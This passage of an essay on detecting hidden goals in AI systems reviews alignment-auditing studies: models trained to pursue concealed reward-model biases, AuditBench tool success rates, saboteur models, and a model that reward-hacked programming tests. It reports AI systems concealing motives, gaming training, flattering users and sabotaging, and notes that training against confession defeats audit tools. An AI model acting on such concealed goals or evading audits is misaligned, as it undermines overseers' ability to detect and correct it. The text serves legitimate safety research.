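The system might also weigh several goals against each other, or pursue one goal under some condition and another otherwise. Since the condition could be anything, the number of possible goals of this last kind is unlimited.

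Kokotajlo's list of possible goals includes a catch-all category, "anything else". He grants that the vast majority of possible goals fall under it, though for most specific ones it is hard to tell a plausible story of how the system would acquire them. That is a reason to give each of them a low probability, but their combined probability could still be high. People who saw a shortened list of reasons why a car might not start gave far too little weight to "all other problems", and readers of this list may do the same.

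*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts instead from how training works. Training strengthens tendencies that cause high-scoring behaviour, so we can ask whether a system with a given motive would act in ways that preserve that motive. In a simplified model of training, three kinds of motive lead to the behaviour that best preserves them. A system might want reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. It might have a long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and behave well in training to keep the power to pursue it. Or it might have a collection of narrow motives that together earn the maximum score.

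In Hanson's terms, this gives reasons for a kind of hypothesis but doesn't identify the particular one, because almost any long-term goal would give a system the same reason to behave well in training. The model also doesn't predict that real systems will have the best-scoring motives. Many current systems probably finish training without adopting cheats that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them.

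Hypotheses can also come from analogy. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns from human writing to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out one of them, the assistant. They therefore recommend reasoning about the assistant much as we would about a human-like character, which lets us draw hypotheses from human psychology. But people already tend to overestimate how closely AI choices resemble human ones, and the analogy won't suggest goals that no human character would have.

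### A motive planted for others to find

To test how well investigators can identify an AI system's goal, researchers need a system whose goal they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a group at Anthropic led by Samuel Marks made one and had other people investigate it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5.

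The model's motive concerned reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. The group first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate, and another was an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The group then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. It also acted on some of the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general motive to please reward models and not just 47 habits.

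Four teams who did not know the motive investigated the model. Three could inspect its internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the motive. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the motive. Four teams are too few to show that access made the difference, since the teams may also have differed in skill, but later experiments suggest that access helps.

The successful teams questioned the model, searched the training data and examined the model's internals with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into recurring patterns that researchers can often label with a topic. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), such tools helped investigators in its earlier experiments trace the odd behaviour back to the training data responsible. This is backward chaining, and it worked partly because the data stated the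 answer in plain words. Someone who finds a document explaining that reward models like chocolate has little need to invent the hypothesis. Investigators would have no such text to find if a goal arose without these documents.

### AI systems as investigators

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that Anthropic's researchers built to play it repeatedly. An agent with chat, data search and tools for examining the model's internals found the motive in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, much as doctors do when they settle on a diagnosis too soon. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Just four independent attempts would include at least one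 success about as often, so probably the agents shared blind spots or the pooling missed some right answers.

A single game may also suit one tool by chance. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 14 hidden behaviours to four models trained in different ways, making 56 in all. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and scepticism about laws regulating AI. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses each time. It succeeded if any of the ten was right, so the score measures whether the agent listed the right hypothesis.

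| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs with the right behaviour among ten guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that got the model to write what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote many openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 test conversations that another program had run | 30.9% |
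| A version of the model pushed towards honesty from inside | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all forms of exploration, because they vary the input widely without a hypothesis about the answer. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the model. But when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, it kept producing users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

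The test conversations in the table came from a fixed list of 106 instructions, mostly about sabotage in high-stakes situations. This is enumeration, and the agent's success depended on what was on the list. The agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 by chat alone. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 by chat alone. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of those agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

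Honesty steering did worst because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents pursued these false leads. How well the tools worked also depended on how the models had been trained. Giving the agent varied texts to continue worked in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. On models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

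Natural language autoencoders are meant to generate hypotheses directly from a model's internals. One copy of the model describes an internal state in words, another rebuilds the state from the description, and training favours descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. In the Anthropic game, an agent with this tool but no access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, against less than 3 per cent without the tool. Typically the agent got the model to do something odd, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and found the act described as a known bias of reward models.

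These descriptions can contain invented details, so the researchers look for repeated themes and check them by other methods. Such errors are acceptable when proposing hypotheses, because a false description wastes only the effort of checking it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the tool mainly helped an agent connect odd habits with the motive behind them. It did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found.

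Where an investigator looks first can matter more than how much evidence is available. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training often found the invented Oxford study almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they seemed to assume that the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there.

### Failing to propose and failing to confirm

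An investigator can miss a goal by never thinking of it or by wrongly rejecting it. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis against the evidence but hard to generate the right one. One of their models cheated on programming tasks by writing code that merely reproduced the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents investigating the model asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not think of the cheating. For another model, the summaries plainly described its enthusiasm growing over a conversation, but the agents reported flattery.

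Bricken and colleagues report that when researchers named a behaviour, another of their agents built a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of runs. The agent that had to find the motive by itself succeeded in 13 per cent. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the gap does not measure how much harder it is to propose a hypothesis than to confirm one, but it is consistent with the AuditBench results.

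An auditor with the right hypothesis could still reject it because of what else it had read. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) told AI auditors which behaviour to look for and varied what else they could read. One behaviour was cheating on impossible programming tasks, which judges scored from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and model, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditors could read records of the same model on a related test. Most of the increase appeared even when they read only the abstract of the paper describing that test. In another pairing, giving the auditors a real codebase to imitate lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

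Many experiments tell the auditors part of the answer. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the auditors had to name a specific preference, such as one for owls, but they were told to look for a preference. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that methods for detecting unusual behaviour generally require someone to specify the behaviour first, and often to supply examples. It proposes comparing a suspect model's internal activity with that of a clean reference model on ordinary text to find differences. This is like measuring every gene at once instead of choosing one. The method requires a reference model without the problem, which the developer of a new system may not have.

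### Habits that nobody planted

Researchers have also explained odd behaviour that nobody intended, and these cases are better evidence about real systems. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. In one conversation, a mention of vodka might have explained the switch, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". The hypothesis led them to faulty training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

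OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* recounts that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. The odd behaviour itself was the clue, because no test or training measurement pointed to the change. The habit became hard to miss only after several generations of models, and OpenAI traced it partly to rewards it had unknowingly given while training a "Nerdy" personality.

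In both cases, the investigators noticed an obvious oddity and worked backwards to a cause in training. Both oddities were habits, which appear in ordinary use. If a goal affected behaviour only in rare situations, investigators might have no oddity to start from.

### How much the planted goals prove

There is a stronger case for generating hypotheses systematically here than in intelligence analysis, where hardly anyone had measured whether a technique puts the right answer on the list. Researchers studying AI systems can write a procedure down, run it hundreds of times and count how often it does. They have learned that pooling many attempts helps, that varied inputs help more than a fixed list of scenarios, and that agents often need help to use good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a text continuation tool, agents did not use it until a helper program did the work for them.

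The first objection to testing investigators on planted goals is that people conceived all of those goals and described them in words, often in the training data itself. The investigators, whether people or language models trained on human writing, draw on much the same ideas. Their scores therefore estimate how often they find goals that someone has already thought of. The scores give little information about unconceived alternatives, which an investigator of a new kind of system has most reason to worry about. Narrow extra training may also leave traces that make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually.

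Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has a dangerous hidden goal, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would find such a goal 58 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5 per cent. If it would find the goal only 22 per cent of the time, which was the average across tools for the hardest models in AuditBench, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. If nobody would think of the goal, the chance stays at 10 per cent. An auditor cannot tell from the clean result which of these figures applies.

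The planted tests are more relevant to the dangerous goals that people have already thought of, which are only some of them. A person working with an AI agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so this shows only that the audit can catch an open saboteur.

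CoinRun partly answers the objection about who chose the goals. The researchers placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to move right without anyone choosing that goal for it. Researchers could train systems on rewards that are ambiguous in many ways at once, ask other people to predict what the systems will pursue when conditions change, and score the predictions. The people who set up the training would still decide which things coincide, but they would not choose which goal the system learns.

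The system may also have no single goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* includes a patchwork of motives among its main possibilities, and mentions a model that cheated on programming tasks but behaved well in conversation. It also admits that its definition of a motive can describe any behaviour, since we can always say that a system wants to do exactly what it does in each situation. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is goal-directed.

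If so, it makes little sense to ask for the one true goal, but some goal hypotheses are still better than others. The hypothesis that the CoinRun agent wanted whatever it did in each level would fit its training perfectly but predict nothing about what it would do at a permeable wall. The hypothesis that it wanted to move right predicts what it did there. A claim about a system's goal is useful if it predicts behaviour in untested conditions. For a patchwork system, an investigator would need a separate claim for each kind of situation, and a way to discover which situations the system treats differently.
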